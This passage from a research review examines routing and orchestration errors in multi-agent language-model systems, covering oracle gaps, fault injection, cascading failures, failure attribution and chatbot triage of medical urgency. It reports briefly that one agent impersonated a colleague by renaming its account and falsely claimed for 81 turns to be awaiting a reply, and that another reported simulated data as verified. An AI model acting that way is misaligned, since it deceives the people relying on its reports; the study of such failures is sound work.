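So many routers may barely beat a fixed model because they choose badly, in which case better routers would do much more. The usual evidence for this is the gap between a system's score and the share of questions that at least one of its agents got right. *OrchestraBench* cites a well-known example from *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, at least one of four models was right in 95.5% of cases, but the combined system was right in only 87.4%.

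All four models work on every question, propose answers and vote until one answer wins, and the winning model writes the final version, so the system isn't a learned router. The percentages imply 198 questions, of which the system got 25 wrong. At least one model had the right answer on 16 of those 25. On 11 of the 16, only one model did, so the others would have had to recognize that its answer was right. The voting procedure also affected which answer won. When models could see earlier votes, the first answer to receive a vote won 67.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% when they couldn't.

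The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 85.9%. The system answered three more questions correctly, which is not a statistically significant difference, and it needs at least four times as many model calls. Tian and colleagues treat the gap between the system's 87.4% and the oracle's 95.5% as room for better coordination. Some of it probably is, but the oracle's score, like any oracle's, is also inflated by lucky successes. The effect can be large here because each question has four answer choices. If none of the four models knows an answer and each guesses independently, the chance that at least one is right is $1-0.75^4$, or 68%, while a router that picks one model in advance is right 25% of the time.

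Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two effects. Let $p_{im}$ be the probability that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly on a single try. The best possible router, which knows all these probabilities but has to choose before it sees an answer, succeeds with probability

$$R_i = \max_m p_{im}$$

The usual oracle looks at one answer from each model and succeeds if any is right. If the models' answers are independent, that happens with probability

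$$U_i = 1-\prod_m (1-p_{im})$$

The difference between $U_i$ and $R_i$ is out of reach for any router that chooses one model in advance.

Chen measured the difference on real questions, using 30 recorded answers per question from each of 11 open models. The difference was 0.4 percentage points on easy school mathematics, 3.5 on harder mathematics and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond. These models are weaker than the four that Tian and colleagues used, so the 5.1 points can't simply be subtracted from Tian and colleagues' gap of about 8. But 5.1 points is large enough to make the whole gap a poor estimate of what better routing could gain.

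The same caution applies to a finding by Li and colleagues. On questions that at most three of their 20 small models got right, the two routers they examined most closely chose a correct model less than a quarter of the time. They call this a failure to find the lone expert. But their totals imply one recorded answer per model per question, so some lone correct answers will be flukes that the same model wouldn't repeat.

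Stronger models shrink both parts of the gap. In November 2026, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* reported 30 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from three models, two of them trained to reason at length. Always using the smaller reasoning model, Nemotron Nano, gave 96.1% accuracy. Picking the model with the best success rate on each problem would give 97.4%. That gain of 1.27 points is an estimate from the same recorded answers. Asking all three models and keeping any right answer would add another 0.59 points. Asking Nemotron Nano three times does about as well as asking all three models once.

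With one recorded answer per model, the oracle's score in that study could have been anywhere from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answers the researcher kept. That range is almost as wide as the gain available from perfect routing. However, the models already solve nearly all of these problems, and harder ones may leave more to gain. The gain also shrinks because the strong models all know the same kind of mathematics. Agents that differ in what they are allowed to look up or do won't converge in this way just because their underlying models improve.

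### Severity, changing pools and later consequences

All of these benchmarks score results by correctness, quality, user preference or cost, and none gives extra weight to a mistake that could hurt somebody. We can use MetaOrch's confusion matrix to estimate roughly what such a weight would change. Suppose that sending a task away from EmergencyBot when it is the best choice does $w$ units of harm, and every other wrong assignment does one. MetaOrch's errors then add up to $12w + 29$, while the untrained rule of always choosing EmergencyBot gives 76. The untrained rule is less accurate, but it does less harm once $w$ exceeds about 4, a fairly modest weight. At the ratio of 50 used earlier for a missed emergency, MetaOrch's total is 629. The calculation ignores how busy EmergencyBot would get, and the tasks are lists of random numbers.

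The severity of a routing mistake can matter for ordinary language models too. Moslem and Kelleher cite a benchmark in which routers that choose by category sent jailbreak attempts to weaker, less safe models and reserved the strongest model for simple questions. Such mistakes would barely affect a count of correct answers.

Recorded answers also fix the pool of agents. Wang and colleagues chose 20 models in early June 2026 and had to add six more in mid-August to keep up with new releases. All 11 models in the benchmark on which Lai and colleagues observed the drift towards GPT-4 date from 2023 or earlier. RouterArena is a live leaderboard for this reason, but it too ranks routers at one moment and doesn't test what they do when an agent disappears or starts performing worse.

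The scoring usually ends with an answer, and in Bala's study it ends before any agent has started work. On an emergency line, a misrouted caller might hang up, repeat the request more clearly or reach an agent that notices the mistake and transfers the call. The same wrong choice could delay help by twenty seconds or lead to a death. Feng and colleagues placed routers inside systems of several agents but scored only the final answer, so a bad assignment that a later agent repaired looks the same as a good one. To find out how far a mistake's effects spread, researchers have to introduce one deliberately and follow it through the later steps, as Chen and colleagues do in *OrchestraBench*'s other experiments.

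## Fault injection and failure traces: how a wrong assignment spreads

Suppose the orchestrator on the emergency line sends the caller with chest pain to the records agent. The agent finds the discharge form and adds a note to its result: "Recently discharged, needs form for employer, no other requests." Only the last three words are wrong. The harm depends on who reads the note, what the records agent has already done, and how soon somebody asks about the pain.

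The general agent writes the reply, and it may receive the note instead of the original call. It then asks the caller whether she wants the form by email or post. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a cascading reliability failure, in which one agent accepts another's faulty output as valid input. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that each relay can also make an error look better supported. After two handoffs, "no other requests" looks like the caller's answer to a question, although no agent asked her one.

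The note may also end up in the caller's file, which every agent can read. If she rings back an hour later and says she feels worse, an agent that relies on the file may treat the call as a follow-up about paperwork. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this kind of spread with equations in which repeated exposure makes an agent more likely to adopt an error. When the researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions, the error moved step by step through systems arranged as a chain.

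Agents don't always adopt a wrong claim they read. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) withdraws an earlier finding that they do. Three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In a later version of the experiment, showing every agent's output to the others seemed to raise the share of contradicted facts from 28.9% to 55.4%. But the language model counting these facts had included sentences that reported the error as another agent's claim. Three other models then relabeled the outputs. Of 50 outputs by the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and none adopted it. No human has checked these labels yet, and the prompts had asked agents to flag discrepancies. The teammates also had the right destination in their own task, whereas an agent that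 receives only the note about the form has nothing to compare it with.

Some consequences remain after the error is gone. If the records agent has emailed the form to the employer, a later agent can correct the note but can't take back the diagnosis printed on the form. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run of this kind in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would not have restored the account's name. The run also lost 22 minutes. On an emergency line, a delay that long could be the main harm, even if every later agent did its job perfectly.

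How far an error spreads depends on how the system divides the work. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tested a group of agents that work on the same problem without assigned jobs and post their findings to a shared store. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4% with or without an eighth that failed at every step, because nothing waited for it. Routing a task to a single agent removes this protection. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) notes that agents working on different subtasks don't back each other up, so all of them have to succeed. A misrouted agent also usually publishes something plausible, unlike the failing agent in the shared-store test, which published nothing.

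### Ten choices with a 5% error rate

If an orchestrator makes ten choices in a job and gets each one wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

So an orchestrator that is right 95% of the time per choice would make a mistake in about 40% of its jobs. The calculation is correct, but real choices are rarely independent. The same model often makes all ten, and several of them may rest on the same misleading summary. The 5% rate is compatible with very different patterns:

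| How the errors fall | Runs with at least one error | Average errors in an affected run |
|---|---|---|
| Always together | 5% | 10 |
| Independently | 40% | 1.25 |
| Never two in one run | 50% | 1 |

There are two reasons to expect real systems to lie between the top two rows. Agents can share weaknesses, as *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes, and an early error can cause later ones through the routes described above. An operator who knows only the error rate per choice therefore can't tell whether to expect many slightly damaged jobs or a few ruined ones. The sum also includes errors that don't lead to failures, because a later agent may notice a wrong assignment and repair it. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

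### Planting faults in a chain of calculations

Chen and colleagues, whose keyword router failed on misleading labels, planted faults in two further *OrchestraBench* experiments. In the first, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through a chain of arithmetic steps, each using the previous result, and inserted one of five faults through the prompt. Every step had a known answer, so they could check exactly which later results the fault had made wrong. They ran each fault 30 times, then repeated the experiment with the same calculation presented as a loan application passing through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager.

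| Planted fault | Right final result, arithmetic | Later steps corrupted, arithmetic | Right final result, loan version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 0 | 70% |
| Unclear delegation | 30% | 1.4 | 40% |
| False information in the context | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Conflicting outputs | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Premature action | 0% | 2 | 0% |

When a tool failed, the model calculated the value by hand. When the instruction was unclear, it guessed the intended operation about a third of the time (95% interval: 13% to 47%). It never recovered from the other three faults, which gave no sign that anything was wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed nearly the same pattern on the arithmetic version, except that Opus recovered from conflicting outputs in 10% of runs.

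Retrying didn't help with the three hidden faults, because the retry started from the same corrupted prompt, reproduced the error and only delayed its detection. On the emergency line, the records agent would produce the same form if asked to try again.

The figures for unclear delegation also suggest that when the model got the affected step wrong, every later step was wrong too. If the model guesses wrong in 70% of runs and each wrong guess corrupts both remaining steps, the average is $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$ corrupted steps per run, which is what Chen and colleagues measured. The averages in the loan version, 1.2 for unclear delegation and 0.6 for failed tools, fit the same rule.

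In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the length of the chain and planted one error near the start. The cascade radius, averaged over the four faults other than tool failure, rose from 0.93 in three-step chains to 4.67 in seven-step chains.

| Steps in the chain | Each of the three hidden faults | Unclear delegation | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.85 |
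| 5 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.80 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.63 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.7 | 4.67 |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that part of this growth follows from the test's structure. Each step uses the previous step's result, so an uncorrected error always reaches the end, and a longer chain has more steps for it to spoil. The hidden faults supply three quarters of the average, and their radius is always the number of steps minus two. Only unclear delegation could have produced a different result. Its radius stays at roughly 63% to 74% of the maximum at every length, so longer chains neither improved the model's chance of catching the error nor made errors spread proportionally further.

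In real work, steps often depend less on each other. On the emergency line, an agent that arranges a wheelchair doesn't need the form, and it may hear about the pain when it calls the patient.

Chen and colleagues also tried letting a language model acting as router correct the error. When they gave it the correct earlier value, its recovery rate from the hidden and delegation faults was 83%, compared with 8% for the simpler policies. In a larger repeat, the rate was 67% with that value and 8% without it. The router needed a trustworthy reference to detect the error. On the emergency line, the closest equivalent to that reference would be the caller's own words, given to each later agent along with the note.

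In all of these runs, a single Claude model played every role in turn, with no separate agents with their own tools and permissions. So the experiments are best read as tests of whether a language model questions what it receives from an earlier step.

### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

The number of runs needed to test every combination of fault, agent and workflow grows quickly. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead measure how each agent responds to errors and calculate the effect on the whole system. Their method, REPA, runs the same question twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a planted error. A language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much the error changed each agent's input and output, with separate scores for factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.

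For each agent $v$, REPA fits two maps to these scores:

$$x_v^{\text{in}} = A_v f_v, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} = M_v\, x_v^{\text{in}}$$

Here $f_v$ lists the changes that reach the agent from the planted error and from earlier agents. $A_v$ describes how strongly those changes show up in the agent's input, and $M_v$ describes how much of a changed input carries over into its output. Yu and colleagues estimate $A_v$ and $M_v$ on one set of questions, then chain them in the order the agents ran to predict the change in the final answer on new questions.

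In a simplified example with one score, say a planted error changes the first agent's input by 0.5 and that agent passes on 80% of the change, so its output changes by 0.40. The second agent's input changes by 90% of that, or 0.36, and the agent passes on half, so the final answer changes by 0.18. If the second agent also reads the planted error directly, REPA adds the effect of that path.

Yu and colleagues tested this with three Qwen language models in six workflows, on questions that require facts from several documents. They compared the system's predicted and measured susceptibility under different conditions, such as where they had planted the error. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match perfectly, averaged 0.84 with REPA. A single map fitted directly from the planted error to the final answer reached 0.47. The average error in the size of the predicted changes differed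 little, at 0.23 with REPA and 0.25 with the direct map. REPA is therefore much better at ranking conditions by fragility than at predicting the size of the damage.

The scores also depend on the language model that assigns them. That model agreed well with two stronger models on changes in factual errors (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), less well on hallucination (0.60), and less consistently on the other two kinds. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

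REPA can also help find an agent that needs repair. An agent's output may get worse only because its input did, so REPA subtracts the decline that the agent probably inherited:

$$r_v = \max\Big(0,\; \Delta h_v - \sum_{u} w_{vu}\,\Delta h_u\Big)$$

Here $\Delta h_v$ is the decline in agent $v$'s work, and the sum is the part of that decline explained by the agents $u$ that feed into it. Suppose the first agent's score drops by 0.5 and the second's by 0.6, of which 0.55 is inherited. A rule that repairs the agent with the largest drop picks the second. REPA subtracts the inherited part, which leaves 0.05 for the second agent, so it picks the first.

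To test this, Yu and colleagues disabled selected agents' functions and let each repair method restore the original role prompt of at most one agent. Accuracy was about 17% with the fault, 31% after REPA's chosen repair, and 32% in the healthy system. Choosing a random agent, the last agent or the one with the largest drop worked less well. The result is encouraging for systems with one broken agent, but in a misrouted call the records agent works normally, so restoring its prompt would change nothing.

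In the same experiments, a factual error in the input shared by all agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4. A misleading summary that an orchestrator sends to every agent resembles the shared error. A wrong assignment of a single subtask is more like the error in one agent's input, but it could lower accuracy by more than 2 to 4 points, because some of the tested workflows had several agents vote on or debate the same question, which can offset one agent's error.

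### Error amplification with and without a coordinator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports figures on how errors spread. It compares single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations and six benchmarks. In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some debate between agents.

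| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The last column is calculated from the share of tasks solved. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. A single agent already fails on more than half of the tasks, so even a team that failed on all of them would have a ratio below 2, and 17.2 cannot mean seventeen times as many failures. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a similar limit. If agents fail independently on separate subtasks, a team of $n$ agents is at most $n$ times as likely to fail as one agent. Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents in their main comparisons, so under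 those conditions the ratio could not exceed 4.

The 17.2 figure measures extra work caused by coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' text. They report a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.3 for failed tasks, somewhat higher than the averages in the table suggest. Once they accounted for other properties of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification factor had no significant effect of its own on performance.

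The breakdown by type of error is more relevant to routing. Centralized teams left out information established earlier in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. Losing the chest pain between the call and the note would be an omission of this kind, so an orchestrator that checks outputs against the original request could plausibly catch it. But if the orchestrator chose the records agent because it read the call as a form request, the form will pass its check. Coordination failures include disputes over who does which task, misread messages and conflicting records. They made up 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. Kim and colleagues give no separate figure for wrong assignments.

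Later papers, including *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, repeat the amplification factors without measuring them again, and there seems to be no published replication. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested another result from the same study, a rule that teams help when a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks. They ran about 7,950 simulated customer conversations about airlines, shops and telephone service. The centralized team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons, each with one model and one kind of service, and tied in the other.

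Yang and Shi also found no measurable reduction in wrongful changes to the database, where a checking orchestrator should have helped most. But their orchestrator planned without seeing the technical descriptions of the tools, and the agent that made the changes carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders exactly as written. The result therefore applies to the team they built, and a better design might do more, but it does show that adding an orchestrator doesn't automatically stop errors from spreading.

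### Ninety-five failed runs

Planted faults show only what can happen, so records of ordinary failures are needed to see what happens in practice. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. Claude read each run from start to finish and filled in a 38-field form, including where the error began, how it spread and whether anything contradicted it. No human has yet checked these annotations systematically, but each one cites specific steps that a reader can look up.

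The median error began 18% of the way through the run. Agents then reused the wrong plan or belief a median of five times, with a range of two to eight, before the final symptom appeared. A common path went from an agent's own notes to a message to another agent, and then to an action.

In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of specialists and describes the task to them. In about 20% of CaptainAgent's 59 failed runs, the manager gave them the wrong task, usually a garbled or substituted version of the question. Choosing better specialists would not have helped, because they never received the real question. Like a routing error, this handoff error leaves capable agents doing irrelevant work.

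In 68 of the 95 runs, some observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent searching for gyms, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

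Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34. None of the responses fully removed the error. Typically the orchestrator changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned in another form. This result looks worse than it is because the sample contains only failed runs, which excludes any run in which an agent repaired the error and went on to succeed. Wang and colleagues found cases in which agents repaired one error and then failed because of another. We can't tell from the study what share of all errors agents correct.

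It also provides little evidence about irreversible actions. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, and no run had consequences outside the test.

### How often developers report the wrong agent

Failed benchmark runs don't include the faults that developers meet when they build and run their own systems. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed problem reports and requests from 21 projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, and kept the 944 that concerned several agents working together. Orchestration and execution problems were the largest category, at 22.0%.

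"Agent selection issue" is one of ten types in that category. It covers routers and managers that fail to give a task to the most suitable agent. For example, a CrewAI user reported that the manager didn't seem to pass queries to the other agents at all. The two most common types were coordination and handoff, with 62 reports, and control flow, with 40, so agent selection accounts for at most 40 of the 944, or about 4%. Another 30 reports concern errors in assigning roles, some of which are closely related to agent selection.

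This share includes only problems that developers noticed and reported, and they may never report a misrouted task that still looks fine. Rehman and colleagues also counted only the first problem in each report, so they would have missed a wrong assignment mentioned second. The true share of routing errors could be well above 4%, but we can't tell from these data how far above.

### Tracing a failure back to its cause

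When a job fails, developers want to know which decision to fix. Researchers who study failure attribution usually look for one responsible agent and one decisive step. Of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 88 came from Who&When, a collection with human labels of this kind. The origin they identified matched the labeled step in 40 of those runs, came earlier in 37 and later in 11. The label is meant to mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while the origin is meant to mark where the error first entered. When the origin came earlier, the plan or fact sheet usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent at the labeled step merely acted on it.

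The difference matters for routers. On the emergency line, someone looking for the decisive mistake might pick the general agent's message about email or post, because that was the last chance to ask about symptoms. But retraining the general agent would not prevent the router from making the same assignment again.

An agent can also be blamed for something that no agent did. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators attributed 21 of the 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the web-browsing agent.

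Many failed runs contain several errors, some of which cause others. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) built a graph of which types of error tend to lead to which others. To check a link, they repaired the earlier error, had a language model continue from that point, and checked whether the later error disappeared. Another language model then uses the graph to look for likely consequences of the errors it has already found.

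On one set of research tasks, this raised GPT-oss-120B's score for naming the types of error from 25.8 to 37.2 out of 100. Its score for getting both the type and the location right rose only from 4.6 to 9.5, and on software tasks this combined score stayed at zero. Automatic attribution can therefore suggest what kinds of error occurred, but developers can't yet rely on it to find the step where they occurred.

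The repair test is also particularly limited for wrong assignments, because Hou and colleagues reuse all tool results from the original run so that only the model's reasoning changes. If a repair moved the chest-pain call to the emergency agent, that agent would need answers about symptoms and ambulance locations, which the original run does not contain.

### Few planted faults are wrong assignments

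Experiments and failure records both show that later agents correct few of the errors made by earlier ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a third kind of test with the same result. In a system with a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure. Repeating the work was also a poor remedy in both the experiments and the records. In *OrchestraBench*, retries reproduced the hidden faults. Wang and colleagues judged that in 56 of the 95 failed runs, restoring an agent's earlier state would only have repeated the fault, because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping.

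Chen and colleagues' router usually repaired the error when it had the right value, but agents in the failed runs mostly ignored evidence that contradicted them. This is probably because the router had explicit permission to compare and correct, while the other agents received the evidence among many other things and had no instruction to look for conflicts. If so, passing the caller's own words to later agents will help only if one of those agents is assigned to check the note against the caller's words.

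Most of the planted faults were false facts, unclear instructions, broken tools or disabled agent roles, none of which changed which agent received the task. MAS-FIRE, an earlier benchmark that Chen and colleagues discuss, also plants faults in how messages travel between agents, which is closer to a routing error. But a wrong assignment changes the skills, tools and permissions behind the answer all at once. The records agent, unlike a corrupted number in a calculation, might recognize that chest pain is outside its job and hand the call back. It might also have no way to reach an ambulance, and then noticing the pain would not be enough. The cascade radii measured so far could therefore be too high or too low for misrouted calls.

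A direct test would run the same simulated call many times with the emergency agent and many times with the records agent, then compare every later step. The contract-review experiment by Ma and colleagues comes close, but the orchestrators, not the researchers, chose the reviewer. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* proposes planting faults where one agent delegates to another, and forcing a wrong choice there would be a natural extension. The test would also need simulated callers who can object, because a real emergency caller who asks for the form may be the first to notice that nobody has asked about her chest.

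## Triage tests: how often AI misjudges urgency

A router can send a caller with chest pain to the emergency agent only if it recognizes that the call is urgent. Triage studies test this by giving a language model a case and comparing the urgency level it picks with the level clinicians chose. They measure how often models misjudge urgency, which is one cause of routing errors, but not how often those errors happen.

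A wrong urgency level sends a case to the wrong agent only if the correct level is assigned to a different agent. Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to 5, for those who should need no tests or procedures. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash matched the recorded human triage on 44.3% of cases, the best result of five models, but it rated 78% of level 1 patients as level 2. That mistake could delay resuscitation in a hospital, but it wouldn't change the outcome for a router that sends both levels to the emergency agent.

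### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

In spring 2026, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues tested how well chatbots recognize psychiatric emergencies (*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 2026). Two psychiatrists chose 28 types of case, such as depression with a risk of suicide. GPT-5.4 wrote one version of each type for each of four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24–48 hours, and immediate assessment. Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to include every fact needed for the decision, turned each version into a message from the patient or someone close to them. Each chatbot read one message at a time and picked an urgency level.

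The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the responses come from only 28 cases and 15 chatbots. The rate was 8.1% on cases that at least three quarters of the clinician raters called emergencies. In the under-triaged cases, the chatbots often identified severe deterioration but gave the absence of a classic sign, such as active suicidal intent, as a reason the case could wait a day or two.

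The chatbots overestimated urgency far more often than they underestimated it. They did so in 763 of their 786 wrong answers, and in 80% of the cases that could wait up to a week. They rated all 23 missed emergencies "24–48 hours", so a router that sent the top two levels to the emergency agent would have caught every emergency in the test. But it would also have sent that agent the same 80% of cases that could wait up to a week.

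The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between urgency levels. Some of the errors therefore depend on how the threshold balances unequal harms, and an operator can move that threshold. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find the threshold a model already uses. The researchers ask the model how likely a patient is to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. The estimated probability at which the model starts to recommend emergency care shows how it weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral. An operator could run this check on a commercial model without access to its internals.

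### Does low confidence give a warning?

Escalating uncertain cases to a human helps only if the router is less confident when it misses an emergency. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked the chatbots to rate their confidence, and the chatbots rated it "high" in all 23 emergencies they missed.

The chatbots gave high confidence ratings to 95.6% of all their answers, so the high ratings on all 23 missed emergencies don't show that they were especially sure of themselves in those cases. If confidence were unrelated to being right, all 23 ratings would still be high with a probability of $0.956^{23}$, or about 36%. The ratings were close to useless as a warning. Only about 73 of the 1,665 were anything other than high, so at least 700 of the 786 wrong answers must have come with high confidence.

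Two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, did better in Zhu, Shi and Zhou's *ELICITED* (2026), where they were less confident when they severely under-triaged a patient than when they were correct. Most of the other models with enough such errors to compare were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more confident. Severe under-triage meant giving an ESI rating of 4 or 5 to a patient whom the hospital had recorded as 1 or 2. All eleven models read the same simulated conversations between a triage clinician and a patient, based on real hospital records, and scored each of the five ESI levels. The highest score counted as the model's confidence.

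The models themselves must explain part of this, at least within *ELICITED*, where all eleven had the same conversations and the same instructions. The other nine were open-weight models, most of them fairly small. It is harder to explain the contrast with the psychiatric test, because no model took part in both and nearly everything else differed too:

| | Psychiatric test | *ELICITED* |
|---|---|---|
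| Case | One message with all the relevant facts | A finished conversation |
| Confidence | A rating, nearly always "high" | The highest of five scores |
| Errors examined | One level too low, on a four-level scale | At least two levels too low, on a five-level scale |
| Models | 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 |

How the models were asked for their confidence is probably an important part of the explanation. A rating that is almost always "high" can't fall much on errors, whatever the model's internal state, whereas a numerical score can drop from 0.8 to 0.5. The size of the error may also matter, since a model that places a patient one level too low may have been confident about a borderline case. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same models for both a rating and a score on the same cases.

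Even the favorable result doesn't yet provide a usable way to flag severe errors. Zhu and colleagues plot average confidence without stating how many severe errors lie behind each average, and two groups can have different averages and still overlap heavily. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calls are severe misses, and a confidence cut-off flags 7 of them along with 300 other calls. Staff would have to review 307 calls to catch those 7, and would still miss the other 3.

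### The ChatGPT Health test

A test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, found a much higher error rate. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Mount Sinai researchers wrote 60 cases and tested each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance. The tool under-triaged more than half of the emergencies. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

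The exact figure was 51.6%, and it rests on very few cases. Only four of the 60 had "emergency department now" as the single correct answer, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Two described asthma and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 versions, giving 64 responses, of which 33 rated the urgency too low. The asthma cases account for 28 of those 33, and a physician who helped check the replication did not agree that they required the emergency department.

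Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the original 60 cases to six other models. The rate of under-triage on the four emergencies depended heavily on the wording of the case and the kind of answer allowed.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam-style instructions | One of four letters | 16.7% |
| Original, without those instructions | Free text | 35.4% |
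| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One of four letters | 20.8% |

When the models answered the rewritten cases in free text, none of their answers were rated less urgent than "within 24–48 hours". The models typically advised being seen that day, and going to the emergency department at once if a blood sugar reading was high. The two language models that graded the answers had to assign each one a single urgency level, and they scored the main recommendation without the condition about blood sugar. But free text is sometimes safer than choosing from a fixed set of letters. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 answers where it had to pick a letter.

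A router is in much the same position as a model that must pick a letter, because it has to name an agent and can't add a condition such as "unless the pain gets worse". Of the 720 free-text answers in the replication, 60% made emergency care depend on something the model didn't know, such as a test result or whether a symptom would return. A router that lacks such information needs a way to question the caller before choosing an agent, and none of these formats tests whether it would ask a good question.

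### Several triage agents against one

Adding agents doesn't necessarily improve judgements of urgency. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 117,000 visits to a children's hospital. They tested it on 353 other visits by comparing its ESI levels with those the nurses had assigned. They also built a team by giving copies of the trained model different roles: one put safety first, one followed the ESI rules strictly, one estimated which resources the patient would need, and one looked for danger signs.

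| Arrangement | Disagreed with the nurse | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent | Seconds per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained model | 25.9% | 13.4% | 12.5% | 0.15 |
| Four agents, one vote | 33.2% | 25.0% | 8.2% | 56 |
| Four agents, discussion and vote | 43.5% | 16.8% | 26.7% | 28 |

Voting nearly doubled under-triage, even though ties went to the more urgent level. A likely reason is that a majority can overrule the agent that puts safety first. The role instructions may also have pulled the model away from the plain task it was trained on. The experiment shows that giving agents specialist roles can make triage worse, but it is weak evidence about teams whose members have different tools or knowledge, because every agent was a copy of the same small model.

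The nurses' levels are an imperfect standard. Physicians who reviewed the first 100 test cases agreed with the nurse on 74, so they disagreed with the nurses about as often as the trained model did. Aljohani and colleagues also left out psychiatric cases and patients who had bypassed normal triage, which removed most level 1 patients. The study therefore provides little evidence about the most urgent patients.

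### Making the model follow a protocol

Triage nurses on telephone lines usually work from written protocols, and a language model can do the same. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a system around 314 guidelines that nurses already use, each covering a complaint such as vomiting. The system reads a short note about the call and works in four steps:

1. It picks out the main reason for the call. This is normally the complaint that the caller states, unless the note contains something clearly more urgent.
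2. It searches for guidelines that fit and selects one.
3. It answers every yes-or-no question in that guideline, from those that would justify an ambulance down to those that allow care at home.
4. It takes the most urgent question answered "yes" and recommends the care attached to it. Some questions instead lead to another guideline, and the system then starts again from there.

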